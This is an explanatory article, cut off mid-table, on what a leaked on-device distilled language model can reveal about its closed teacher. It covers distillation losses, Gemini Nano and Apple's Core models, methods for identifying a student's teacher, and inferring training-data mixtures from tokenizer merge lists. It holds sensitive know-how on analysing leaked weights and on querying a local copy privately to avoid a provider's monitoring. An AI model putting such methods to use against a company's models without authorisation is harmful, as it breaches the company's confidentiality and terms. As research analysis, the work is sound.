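# What a distilled model taken from a device reveals about its closed teacher

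## How a small model on a device carries information about a closed one

Distillation trains a small language model on the outputs of a larger one. Companies use it to make models small enough to run on a phone, laptop or browser. The larger model is often closed, meaning that customers can send it text and get text back, but the model itself stays on the company's servers. The small model must be stored as a file on the customer's machine, where someone may copy it and take it apart. Researchers call the small model the student and the large one the teacher. Because the student was trained on the teacher's outputs, a leaked student is indirect evidence about a teacher that has not leaked. The quality of that evidence depends on what passed between the two models during development.

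### Weights, tokens and probabilities

A language model takes some text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or sometimes a single byte. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens using a fixed list called the vocabulary. Gemma 2, a family of models that Google lets anyone download, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024, *Gemma 2*).

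The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned. The smallest Gemma 2 has about 2.6 billion weights. About 590 million of them form a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, so a developer can't easily give a trained model a different tokenizer.

For every token in the vocabulary the network computes a score, z. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

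$$P(x) = \frac{e^{z_x}}{\sum_y e^{z_y}}$$

To write text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probabilities contain more information than the text. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 0.90 to Canberra, 0.08 to Sydney and 0.02 to Melbourne (assuming each city is one token and no other token has any probability). Someone who reads only the answer "Canberra" learns nothing about the other two.

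### The soft and the hard objective

In ordinary training the target at each position is whichever token really came next in the text. That token counts as 1 and every other token as 0, which *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, a November 2026 paper on how much of the teacher's distribution a student needs, calls a one-hot target. Soft distillation replaces this target with the teacher's whole distribution. The Gemma Team trained its 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models this way, minimising

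$$L = -\sum_{x} P_T(x \mid c)\,\log P_S(x \mid c)$$

where c is the text so far, P_T is the teacher's probability for token x and P_S is the student's. The sum runs over the vocabulary. It equals a constant that depends only on the teacher, plus a measure of the gap between the two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), so it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The text itself can come from anywhere. The teacher doesn't have to write it, only to supply probabilities for it.

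Hard distillation uses only text the teacher generated. The student trains on this text as it would on human writing, and the loss at each position is −log P_S of the one token the teacher produced.

In the Australian example, suppose student A matches the teacher exactly, while student B swaps the probabilities of two cities, giving Sydney 0.02 and Melbourne 0.08. If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the hard loss is 0.105 for both students (using natural logarithms), so training on it doesn't favour A. The soft loss is 0.375 for A and 0.458 for B, so training on it pushes B towards the teacher's ranking of Sydney and Melbourne, even though the teacher would rarely give either answer.

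If the teacher completed the same sentence thousands of times, "Sydney" would appear in about 8% of the completions, and the average hard loss would approach the soft loss. But a training set rarely repeats a context, so a student trained with the hard loss usually gets one sampled completion per context, while a student trained with the soft loss gets the teacher's full table of probabilities. Developers also tend to filter the teacher's text before training on it, which shifts the frequencies the student learns from.

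Other arrangements fall in between. A teacher's probabilities can be highly concentrated on a few tokens, so a developer can save storage by keeping only the probabilities of the most likely ones. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* examines the effects of this truncation. The Gemma Team also had the student generate text and the teacher supply the targets for it, which corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

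Soft distillation compares the two models' probabilities token by token, so both need the same list of tokens, which matters to someone examining a leaked student. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) offers ways around this and tests them on a Qwen teacher and a Gemma student with very little vocabulary in common, but one of its approximations takes roughly half a second to produce the probability of a single token. Most developers who want soft targets will find it easier to give the student the teacher's tokenizer. Hard distillation doesn't require a shared token list, and any customer of the teacher can collect the text for it, though the terms of service may forbid it. Full probabilities are normally available only to whoever runs the teacher.

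Companies distill small models because it improves their quality. The Gemma Team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with and without a teacher. Its average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 without one and 67.7 with a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

### Four routes from teacher to student

A student can carry information about its teacher because the developers reused parts of the teacher, trained both models on the same data, used the teacher's outputs as training targets, or put both models through the same post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse. *Gemma 2* is a useful public example because it touches on all four, and Google develops the open Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models. The paper never names the teacher of the released models, but a reference to "our target distillation from 27B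 to 9B" suggests that the largest Gemma 2 model taught the middle one.

Reused parts give the most exact information, because the observer is looking at a copy. Gemma 2 has the same tokenizer as Gemini. A developer can also reuse the chat template (the special tokens and layout that mark who is speaking in a conversation), the design of the network's layers, or the starting weights, if the student began as a cut-down version of the teacher or both descend from the same earlier model. Size doesn't carry over. The three Gemma 2 models have 26, 42 and 46 layers, and no one could work out the other two numbers from the smallest model. The observer also sees only the student's copy, and needs separate evidence that the teacher has the same part.

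If a small model shares training data with its teacher, it can reveal the languages and subjects the teacher learned from, the date at which the teacher's data ends, and passages that both models memorised. This evidence is weaker, because developers often change the data for a small model. The Gemma Team trained its largest Gemma 2 model on 13 trillion tokens and its smallest on 2 trillion, mostly in English and with no images. It chose the data mixture (the shares of different sources) through trial runs "similar to the approach in Gemini 1.0", but a similar method doesn't imply the same mixture. Someone who inferred Gemini's training data from Gemma 2's would have wrongly concluded that Gemini was a text-only model with little focus on languages other than English.

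The teacher's outputs carry information about its behaviour: the claims it makes, its phrasing, its mistakes, how it works through a problem and, with soft targets, how it ranks the answers it doesn't give. They don't carry its construction, because the soft objective depends on the teacher only through P_T. Two teachers with completely different internals but identical probabilities would produce identical students. An observer can still guess at a teacher's size from the amount of knowledge in its student, but many different teachers could have produced the same student.

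A student's file size also limits how much it can retain from its teacher. A 4 GB file holds about 32 billion bits. If a developer trained a model of that size on 2 trillion tokens, the number used for the smallest Gemma 2, the model could store on average about a sixtieth of a bit for each position at which the teacher supplied a target. The student will keep patterns that recur very often and lose most of what appeared only once in the teacher's targets.

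A small model that shares post-training with a closed one can reveal how the developer wants its models to behave, including which kinds of request they refuse, how they hedge and how they format answers. In *Gemma 2*, a larger model, again unnamed, wrote most of the example responses. The developers added data that encourages hedging and refusals, "following Gemini", and filtered out examples with "mistaken self-identification", which would include any where the teacher's text misnamed the model. So a developer may have deleted some of the most obvious traces of a teacher just by cleaning its data.

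A student model can pick up the same trait from different sources, and what the trait reveals about the teacher depends on the source. For example, a student might decline a certain medical question. If it learned to do so from the teacher's answers, the teacher probably declines too. If it learned from refusal examples written for the whole product line, the refusal reveals company policy, and the teacher may have had a different version of that policy or been exempt from it.

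### Gemini Nano in Chrome and on Android

Gemini Nano is Google's small model for devices. Google has offered it in the Chrome browser since 2024, according to a company statement in Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*. The article's reporter found the weights file on his own Mac in May 2026. Petrovic (2025), in *What does Gemini think about your brand?*, found a file of about 3 GB in a test version of the browser. Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, put the current size at about 4 GB. Copies of Gemini Nano's weights have circulated publicly since 2024, so the older versions have already been disclosed.

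According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome chooses a model version to suit the machine, for example one with 4 billion parameters for a faster graphics processor and one with 2 billion for a slower one. Some features also need an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits the base model to one task. Google replaces the base model regularly, and each update is a complete new download because the weights can differ so much between versions. Somebody who keeps the old files therefore has a dated series of models and can look for changes between them.

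Google (2026) reported that Gemini Nano had reached more than 140 million Android devices by April 2026. The newest generation, Gemini Nano 4, is much rarer. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, counted seven phones that supported it at the end of August. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, presented the open Gemma 4 models as its foundation. This establishes which model Google started from, but not which larger model, if any, taught Gemma 4.

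### Apple's models and Gemini's outputs

Apple's case is more complicated because the teacher belongs to another company. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June, Apple introduced the resulting five models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on devices. Core has 3 billion parameters, and Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only some of them at a time. The other three models run on servers.

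Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, was more specific with reporters. He described four of the five models, including both device models, as "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. So by Apple's own account, information about Gemini could have reached these models through its outputs. His phrase doesn't show whether Apple trained on Gemini's text, on its full probabilities, or on something less direct, such as Gemini's ratings of answers from Apple's models. The reporter, rather than Subramanya, described Google's contribution as "distillation-based", though that is a natural reading of the quote.

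It is less clear whether Apple also reused parts of Gemini. Apple wrote that all five models "shared a common initial foundation", but did not say whose it was. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told the same reporters that Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its customers. Taken literally, his statement doesn't rule out Google weights that were never deployed to customers. If the foundation came from Google, a leaked Core model might contain altered Gemini-family weights. If Apple built it alone, the leak would contain an imitation of Gemini's behaviour and perhaps a few borrowed components. There is fairly good evidence for one such component, the vocabulary of a Google tokenizer, which Core Advanced appears to use.

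A leaked device model is evidence about Apple's own closed server models as well as the teacher, because the server models and the model on the phone were built from the same foundation.

### What comes with the weights

A leak from a device usually includes more than the weights. The device package is everything the company ships with the student, and *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) gives the most detailed public inventory of one. Simon watched which files a Mac read while Core Advanced was running and combined that with the system log and Apple's public commands, without opening any model files. The right-hand column of this table is a judgement about what each part could show, based on the four routes.

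| Part of the package | What it does | Where it turned up | What it could show about the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the student learned | Chrome (Engadget), Apple (Simon) | Behaviour, some training data, some post-training; much more if the starting weights are the teacher's |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens | Apple (Simon) | An exact copy of the teacher's, if the developer reused it |
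| Image encoder | Turns pictures into something the model can process | Apple (Simon) | Possibly a reused part |
| Adapters | Fit the base model to one task | Chrome (Google), Apple (Simon) | Little; mostly the company's plans for its own features |
| Draft model | Guesses a few tokens ahead for the main model to check | Apple (Simon) | Little; its job is to predict the student |
| Configuration and prompts | Set up the model and give it standing instructions | Chrome (Petrovic) | How the developer words instructions |
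| Safety models and lists of banned tokens | Screen requests and answers | Apple (Simon) | The developer's safety policy, which may or may not match the teacher's |

The size of a part is a poor guide to what it reveals. The main file in Apple's package is 4.95 GB, and the adapter that Simon observed has 28.7 MiB of changeable weights. A prompt takes up only a few hundred bytes, but anyone can read it without analysis.

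### Marginal disclosure

Much of what a leaked student shows about its teacher was already public or available to anyone willing to pay for access to the teacher. Marginal disclosure is what an observer learns from the student beyond what is public or can be learned by querying the teacher. For a particular claim, such as "the teacher uses this tokenizer", it is measured by how much the package changes a well-informed observer's confidence. A move from 95% to 97% is a small disclosure and a move from 30% to 90% is a large one, regardless of how much skill or time the analysis took.

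By this standard, the Gemini Nano 4 package should be a modest leak. Its base model is a free download, so the network's layout and most of its behaviour were public before the first phone shipped. The package adds only whatever Google changed between Gemma 4 and Gemini Nano 4, plus the adapters and prompts. Apple offers no open counterpart to Core Advanced, so a comparable leak from a Mac would start from much less public knowledge, at least about Apple's own work.

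Access to the teacher makes a leaked student less valuable mainly as a source of information that reached the student through the teacher's outputs. The student is a compressed and somewhat inaccurate record of how its teacher answers, so if access to the teacher is on sale, an observer can get a better record by querying it directly. But queries cost money, the provider can watch for suspicious patterns and cut off the account, and customers typically get only text, or at best a few of the top probabilities. With the student's file on disk, an observer can run any number of queries in private and get the full probability distribution every time. The leaked student should therefore be compared with the queries an observer could realistically make to the teacher, perhaps a few thousand for a hobbyist and vastly more for a well-funded competitor.

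The baseline also changes over time. Google's release of Gemma 4 in April 2026 reduced the marginal disclosure from a future leak of Gemini Nano 4, before Nano 4 was available to leak. Marginal disclosure can also rise. When a company retires a teacher, nobody can query it any more, so students already on people's machines become some of the best remaining evidence of how it behaved. In the extreme case, the company never released the teacher, so the baseline is only what the company has published, and almost anything the student reliably shows about the teacher is new.

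## Establishing which model taught the student

Before using a leaked student to learn about its teacher, an observer has to establish the student's lineage, meaning which model or models taught it, directly or through others. Suppose a student refuses to discuss a certain drug, and the observer believes it learned this from Gemini. If a smaller open model taught it instead, the refusal is evidence about the open model. The same mistake would undermine every later conclusion about the teacher's size, training data or behaviour, and nothing in the student's file would show the mistake.

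The easiest evidence to obtain is the developer's own documentation, but for Gemini Nano it is incomplete. Google's statement that Gemini Nano 4 starts from Gemma 4 doesn't identify a teacher for either model. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), Nano 4 Fast builds on Gemma 4 E2B and Nano 4 Full on the larger E4B. Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) calls E2B and E4B "distilled", but it doesn't name a teacher and may only mean that the models are small. Google's statement also doesn't cover nano-v3, the version on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26.

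### Chains of teachers

A correctly identified teacher may itself have been distilled from a larger model. Running a frontier model over trillions of tokens is expensive, so a developer may first distill it into a mid-sized model and then use that to teach the small one. (Google probably did something like the second step with Gemma 2.) The small model then imitates the mid-sized one, including its mistakes, and reflects the frontier model only where the mid-sized one copied it well. Some traits may survive several rounds of distillation, since a student can pick up a teacher's habits even from text on unrelated subjects, but an observer can't assume that any particular trait did.

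Chains are common among open models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes software that reads the official papers, model pages and code for a release, then does the same for every model and dataset they mention. For four well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. The fine-tuning data of a model called DR Tulu led back to Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 3.7 through an intermediate called ScholarQA. In several cases the developers hadn't known about a dependency. The count includes some models that didn't teach, but only filtered data or converted scanned pages to text. But it leaves out everything that developers didn't disclose, and the makers of closed students disclose much less.

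An observer will struggle to identify a student's earlier teachers from the student alone. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) took students that had learned from one teacher, trained them further on 800 answers from another, and tried to identify the teacher from the students' writing. Their test picked the new teacher for 16 of 36 students after 40 of the new answers, and for all 36 after 200. In a separate run with 18 students, they removed the new teacher from the list of candidates at the end of training. The test then picked the original teacher for 6 students, no better than guessing.

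In that experiment, both teachers taught the student directly. In a chain, the student never trains on the frontier model's text, so that model's traces are probably even fainter.

### Comparing probabilities

An observer who has the student's weights can run any input through it, and can often query the suspected teacher as well. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, designed a test for this situation, using image models. The observer has no training data, so they first train a second network to produce images that the student classifies with high confidence. They feed these images to the student and to each candidate teacher, and measure how far apart the two models' probabilities are. Candidate k's score over N images is

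$$S_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{D(P_S(x_n)\,\|\,P_k(x_n)) + \epsilon}$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same gap that soft distillation minimises, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The candidate with the highest score is the predicted teacher.

With 100 images, this method identified the correct teacher out of four 87% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and out of three 75% of the time on the harder ImageNet. A variant that compares the outputs as a set did slightly better on both. Shi and colleagues also tested ten public text-to-image models with three possible teachers. They compared the generated images directly and identified the correct teacher every time. The method became unreliable when imitating the teacher made up less than half of the student's training objective. Such a student could be as similar to an unrelated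 model that shared its architecture as to its teacher.

They left language models to future work, and the method doesn't transfer easily, because a closed language model usually returns text without the full probabilities. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using the student's probabilities instead. They collected each candidate teacher's answers to public prompts, mostly maths problems, and computed the probability the student assigned to them. Used alone, this measure was misleading, because some models write text that almost any model can predict easily. It never identified the teacher when the teacher was Qwen-3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B.

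So they also scored the text with a reference model, ideally a checkpoint (a saved copy) of the student from before the distillation:

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_R(y_i^{(k)}) - \ell_S(y_i^{(k)})\right]$$

Here y is candidate k's answer to prompt i, and ℓ is the average negative log probability per token under the reference R or the student S. A high score means training made candidate k's writing more predictable to the student. The correction greatly improved the results. With it, Rawat and colleagues picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students they had trained, and out of ten for seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

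This would be much harder with a leaked device model if the teacher's reasoning were hidden or the observer had no checkpoint from before the distillation. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before each answer, and when Rawat and colleagues hid the reasoning and scored only the final answers, accuracy fell to zero. Closed reasoning models often hide their reasoning or show only a summary. The choice of checkpoint also mattered when Jang and colleagues ran the same test on 12 public models that other groups had developed from DeepSeek-R1's students. On maths prompts, the test was correct for all 12 with the original checkpoint, but for only 3 with a checkpoint from after the distillation.

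Comparing Gemini Nano 4 with the public Gemma 4, the obvious reference, would reveal only teaching that happened between Gemma 4 and Nano 4. Anything both models had learned from Gemma 4's own teacher would cancel out. Apple's Core Advanced has no public counterpart to compare it with.

### Sentence patterns

Other tests use only what the student writes. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, on text from five open teachers. They first measured how much each student's wording resembled each teacher's, but these scores were nearly useless for identifying the teacher. A classifier using them had an average AUC of about 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

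They then replaced each word with its part of speech, so "The old house stood" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers apart by the 50 most common four-tag patterns in the teachers' text, then applied it to the students' text. In their results table (the running text gives somewhat different figures), accuracy ranges from 0.51 to 0.71 across seven datasets, against 0.2 for guessing. A classifier trained on runs of one to four actual words scored 0.44 to 0.68, and was slightly better than the part-of-speech classifier on one dataset. So wording carries some information about the teacher, but simple overlap is a poor way to extract it.

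Jang and colleagues developed the idea further by counting patterns of three to five tags, discarding those that all candidates use about equally, and correcting for candidates whose writing resembles everyone else's. With ten candidates, they correctly traced all 12 DeepSeek-R1 descendants on both maths and conversation prompts, while the earlier part-of-speech classifier traced 9 on maths and 1 on conversation. Ten of the 12 had been trained further, mostly with reinforcement learning, without any new DeepSeek-R1 text. This matters for device models because developers usually keep training a student after distilling it.

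### Expert routing

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks (the experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student inherits its teacher's routing patterns. They recorded how often each expert handles each subject and which experts tend to work together.

Outsiders can't see a closed model's routing, so researchers trained an open mixture-of-experts model on the teacher's answers to 280 prompts and used that model's routing as a proxy. Because experts are numbered arbitrarily, the researchers compared the proxy with the student using the matching of experts that made the two most similar.

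The teacher was DeepSeek-R1. For each of nine datasets, Li and colleagues trained one student with distillation and one without, then used the test to identify the distilled one. The test was correct for 8 of the 9 pairs. (They report 94%, which is an average over four subject groups of unequal size.) When they also built proxies for the students, it was correct for all nine.

These are good results on an easy version of the problem. Every test used the same teacher and two students, exactly one of which had learned from it, so guessing would have been right half the time. The experiment therefore gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't show that the method can tell one teacher from another. A match also isn't evidence about the teacher's architecture. The proxy learned only from text and has 64 routed experts per layer where DeepSeek-R1 has 256, so the "routing habits" are an indirect measure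 of how the teacher writes.

### False leads

Whether a model calls itself by the name of another company's assistant is weak evidence of whether that assistant taught it. A model can learn to write "I am ChatGPT" from web pages that quote ChatGPT, and a developer can delete such sentences from the teacher's output before training, as Google did for Gemma 2. When Li and colleagues tried to identify distilled students by tricking them into revealing their teacher's identity, the accuracy was 0%.

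A student can pick up a model's style from chatbot text on the web, without anyone having distilled that model. Li and colleagues also warn that models with similar training data behave alike even without distillation. Rawat and colleagues may have found an example of style spreading through the web. OpenAI's o1 uses unusual typographic characters far more than other models do, and they found a clear trace of this habit in four students they had trained on its text. They also found a weaker but statistically significant trace in three Gemma 3 models, which they had chosen as controls because they didn't expect these models to have learned from o1. The two Gemma 2 controls, which predate o1, showed none. Perhaps o1's text had spread across the web by the time Google collected data for Gemma 3, though the experiment can't confirm that. An observer should at least check whether unrelated models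 of the same age show the same trait.

Two students of one teacher also resemble each other, sometimes more than either resembles the teacher. Jang and colleagues' test correctly picked DeepSeek-R1 from a list of ten candidates as the teacher of each of seven public students. When they added the other six students to the list for each one, their test picked DeepSeek-R1 for only one of the seven, as did every other text-only method they tried. Rawat and colleagues' method, which has access to earlier checkpoints, still identified the teacher for six.

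Text is therefore better evidence of a model's family than of the specific model. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes a test for the family that assigned two students of GPT models to the GPT family, even though one was built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model.

### What a positive result is worth

Most of these accuracy figures come from experiments that only involved picking the teacher from a list of candidates that included it. An observer with a leaked student has to decide whether a particular candidate was the teacher at all, and the answer depends on how plausible that candidate was beforehand.

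Suppose a test flags 90% of true teachers and 5% of other models. An observer applies it to 100 students with ten candidates each, of which exactly one is the true teacher. That makes 1,000 comparisons. The test flags 90 of the 100 true teachers and 45 of the 900 other candidates, so only 90 of the 135 flags are right:

$$P(\text{teacher} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = \frac{2}{3}$$

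If the candidate had started at even odds, the same flag would raise the probability that it was the teacher to about 95%. Documentation can justify higher starting odds, as can a tokenizer shared by the student and the candidate.

Real error rates can be much higher than 5%. When Rawat and colleagues included "none of the candidates" as a possible result, their test identified the right teacher for 13 of 19 students. They then removed the true teacher from the list. The test never wrongly accepted another model when it had been calibrated on other students of the same teacher, but it did so for 5 of 19 students when it had been calibrated without that teacher. Only the second kind of calibration is possible for a closed model with no confirmed students. At those rates, a positive result would be right about 72% of the time if there was an even chance that the list contained the teacher,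 and about 22% of the time if the chance was one in ten.

Jang and colleagues had no false alarms in the same kind of trial and detected the teacher for 18 of 19 maths students and 15 of 19 conversation students. But with only 19 students in each group, zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Agreement between several text-based tests doesn't add much, because they tend to fail together, as they did when Jang and colleagues put the other students on the list.

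For models on phones and laptops, the teacher's family is often easy to identify. Apple has said that it used outputs from Gemini frontier models, and Google is the obvious source of any teacher for Gemini Nano. Identifying the specific Gemini model and its date is harder, and Jang and colleagues caution that successive releases may produce text too similar for a test to tell them apart. Unless documentation or a copied component identifies the version, an observer can attribute what the student reveals only to the Gemini family.

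## Reading the tokenizer

Developers often give a student its teacher's tokenizer unchanged. An observer who recognises the copy can narrow the list of possible teachers, sometimes to one generation of a model family. The tokenizer also carries statistical traces of the text its developer used to build it, which an observer can study without running the model.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method first used to compress files. The developer collects a large sample of text and splits it into words, then into single bytes or characters. Software counts every pair of neighbouring units within the words, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

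In the text "that cat sat at the mat", the pair a–t occurs five times, t–h occurs twice, and every other pair occurs once. The first merge creates the token "at". After a recount, t–h is the most frequent pair, so the second merge creates "th". The word "that" now takes two tokens, "th" and "at".

The software keeps the merges in order because the tokenizer normally applies them to new text in the same order. With this list, "bath" becomes b, at, h. If "th" had come first, it would become b, a, th. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) applied an open model's merges in random order, and a score for how closely its longer writing resembled human text fell from 0.90 to 0.25. But the model did about as well as usual when they ignored the merge list and always took the longest token that matched the start of the remaining text.

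The merge list records which pairs were most common in the developer's sample. Sawada and Goyal point out that an unordered vocabulary contains less information. But developers commonly number tokens in the order they were created, and Hayase, Liu and colleagues note in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that anyone can rebuild the whole merge list from a vocabulary in that order.

### Why students inherit tokenizers

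Soft distillation is easiest when the two models share a vocabulary, because the developer can then compare their probabilities row by row.

Suppose instead that the teacher has a single token for "Canberra" and the student has to write "Can" and then "berra". The student has no token to match the teacher's 0.90 for "Canberra". It must first assign a probability to "Can", which could also begin "Cancún" or "Candle". To get a target for that probability, the developer would have to add up the teacher's probabilities for everything that starts with those letters, including words the teacher spells out in several shorter tokens. The student also takes two steps to write a word that the teacher writes in one, so their token positions no longer line up.

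An observer would therefore expect to find a shared tokenizer after soft distillation. Finding one doesn't prove soft distillation, because the developer may have copied a good tokenizer to save work or inherited it with the starting weights. A mismatch makes soft distillation from that teacher less likely, but the student could still have trained on the teacher's text.

A match also rarely singles out one model, because companies keep tokenizers for years. OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, and GPT-3.5's for GPT-4.

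### The tokenizer in Apple's Core Advanced

Simon's October 2026 study of Core Advanced shows how much an observer can learn without a leak. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so he opened no model files. He used Apple's public commands to study how the model "counts text" and answers, and ran open models on the same Mac for comparison. He concluded that Core Advanced uses the 262,144-entry vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. He called the tokenizer "the one part of Google you can measure from outside" and published his scripts and data.

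Token counts can be strong evidence of which tokenizer a model uses. Apple gives developers a function that returns the number of tokens in any text, and demonstrates it in the 2026 video *Foundation Modelフレームワークの新機能*. A single count is weak evidence, since many tokenizers would split a short English sentence into the same number of tokens. But their counts tend to differ for rare words, unusual scripts and runs of spaces. A wrong candidate that gave the right count for 70% of test strings would match all of 20 unrelated strings less than once in a thousand attempts.

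The vocabulary size alone would be much weaker evidence, because 262,144 is 2 to the power of 18 and two developers could easily pick it independently.

A coincidence is less likely because Apple already had a recent multilingual tokenizer of its own. 9to5Mac reported that Apple made its tokenizer 50% larger in 2025, when it raised the multilingual share of its training data from 8% to 30%. The toolkit that Apple provided for customising its device model came with a tokenizer of about 150,000 entries, according to a developer's post on Apple's site, *backDeploy SystemLanguageModel.tokenCount*. Apple apparently replaced its tokenizer with Google's vocabulary in the generation of models it developed with Google.

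Anyone can download Google's vocabulary, so the match doesn't show that Google gave Apple anything private. *Gemma 3 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)* lists all 262,144 entries with their numbers and scores. The match makes it more likely that Apple started from Google's weights or trained on Gemini's full probabilities, since either would have given Apple a reason to use Google's vocabulary. But Apple could also have trained only on Gemini's text and chosen the vocabulary because it was good. The match doesn't contradict Craig Federighi's statement that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to customers, because a tokenizer isn't a model.

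The tokenizer does offer a weak clue about the teacher's version. Gemma 2 has a slightly smaller vocabulary than Gemma 3 and shares it with the Gemini models of its time. If Gemma 3 also shares its vocabulary with Gemini, and if Apple used soft distillation, the teacher was probably a Gemini model from Gemma 3's generation or later. The clue applies only to the main model, because Simon found that Apple's safety models use a different, smaller tokenizer.

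### Estimating a data mixture from merges

Programmers indent code with runs of spaces, so a tokenizer trained on a lot of code will merge two spaces very early. Hayase and colleagues used this kind of clue to develop data mixture inference, a method for estimating the shares of languages, code and other sources in the tokenizer's training text. The observer needs the merge list and some example text for each category.

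Suppose there are only two categories, English and code, and the observer counts three pairs in equal amounts of each:

| Pair | Count in English | Count in code |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 2 | 9 |
| th | 10 | 1 |
| | 1 | 5 |

Let a be the share of English in the tokenizer's sample, so the share of code is 1 − a. If the first merge in the list is the double space, it must have been at least as common in the mixture as "th":

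$$2a + 9(1-a) \ge 10a + 1(1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \le 0.50$$

English made up at most half of the sample. The double space must also have been at least as common as "()", but that is true for any mixture of the two, so it adds nothing. If the second merge is "th", it must have been at least as common as "()":

$$10a + 1(1-a) \ge 1a + 5(1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \ge \tfrac{4}{13} \approx 0.31$$

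The first two merges have narrowed the share of English to between 31% and 50%. The second merge creates a new pair, "th" followed by "e". Suppose the observer finds this pair 7 times in the English text and once in the code. If the third merge is "()", then "()" must have been at least as common as the new pair, so the share of English is at most 40%.

Real merge lists have tens of thousands of entries, and each one gives an inequality for every pair it beat. Write α_i for the share of category i, and c for the number of times a pair occurs in the example text for that category after the observer has applied all the earlier merges. If m is the pair that the tokenizer merged at step t, then for every rival pair p

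$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p}$$

The observer looks for non-negative shares that add up to one and satisfy all of these inequalities. This is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem in which every condition constrains a weighted sum.

The example text never exactly matches the developer's, so some inequalities will contradict each other. In the toy case, if the observer's code contained little indentation and the count for two spaces was 4 instead of 9, the first merge would limit English to at most 27%, while the second would still require at least 31%. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations by adding one adjustable amount for each merge and one for each rival pair. The programme then finds the shares that need the smallest total adjustment.

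The full problem is very large because the number of inequalities grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size. Hayase and colleagues used at most the first 30,000 merges. They solved the problem with a small set of inequalities, added any others that the solution violated, and repeated this until it violated none. This took up to a day on ordinary processors for a commercial tokenizer, so a hobbyist could afford to do it.

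### Accuracy on known mixtures

To test the method, Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers for each type of mixture, each on 10 GB of text in random proportions, and then tried to recover the proportions. They compared it with two simpler methods, one based on how efficiently the tokenizer encodes each category and the other on how many vocabulary entries belong to each. The table shows their results converted into a typical error in percentage points.

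| Mixture | Random guessing | Better of the two simpler methods | Data mixture inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 20 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 112 natural languages | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 5 | 0.06 |
| Web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

Guessing looks good for 112 languages only because the average share is below 1%. The method works best on natural languages, which have very different letter pairs. English books and web pages mostly contain the same words, so their counts differ only subtly.

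An observer should expect much larger errors in practice, because the example text in these tests came from the same source as the tokenizer's training text, and nobody outside a company knows exactly which web pages or books it used. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web text in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. It also rose to about 0.9 points for tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes, such as those of Gemma and the first LLaMA models. The method still did much better than guessing when the researchers left up to 50 of the 112 languages out of the calculation.

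An error of one or two percentage points hardly matters when judging whether a tokenizer's training sample was mostly code, but it is several times larger than the whole estimate for a language with an estimated share of 0.3%.

### GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to tokenizers that companies had released, often so that customers could estimate the cost of their queries. These are some of the estimated shares, in per cent:

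| Tokenizer | English | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2 | 62.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 21.3 | 30.2 | 48.5 |
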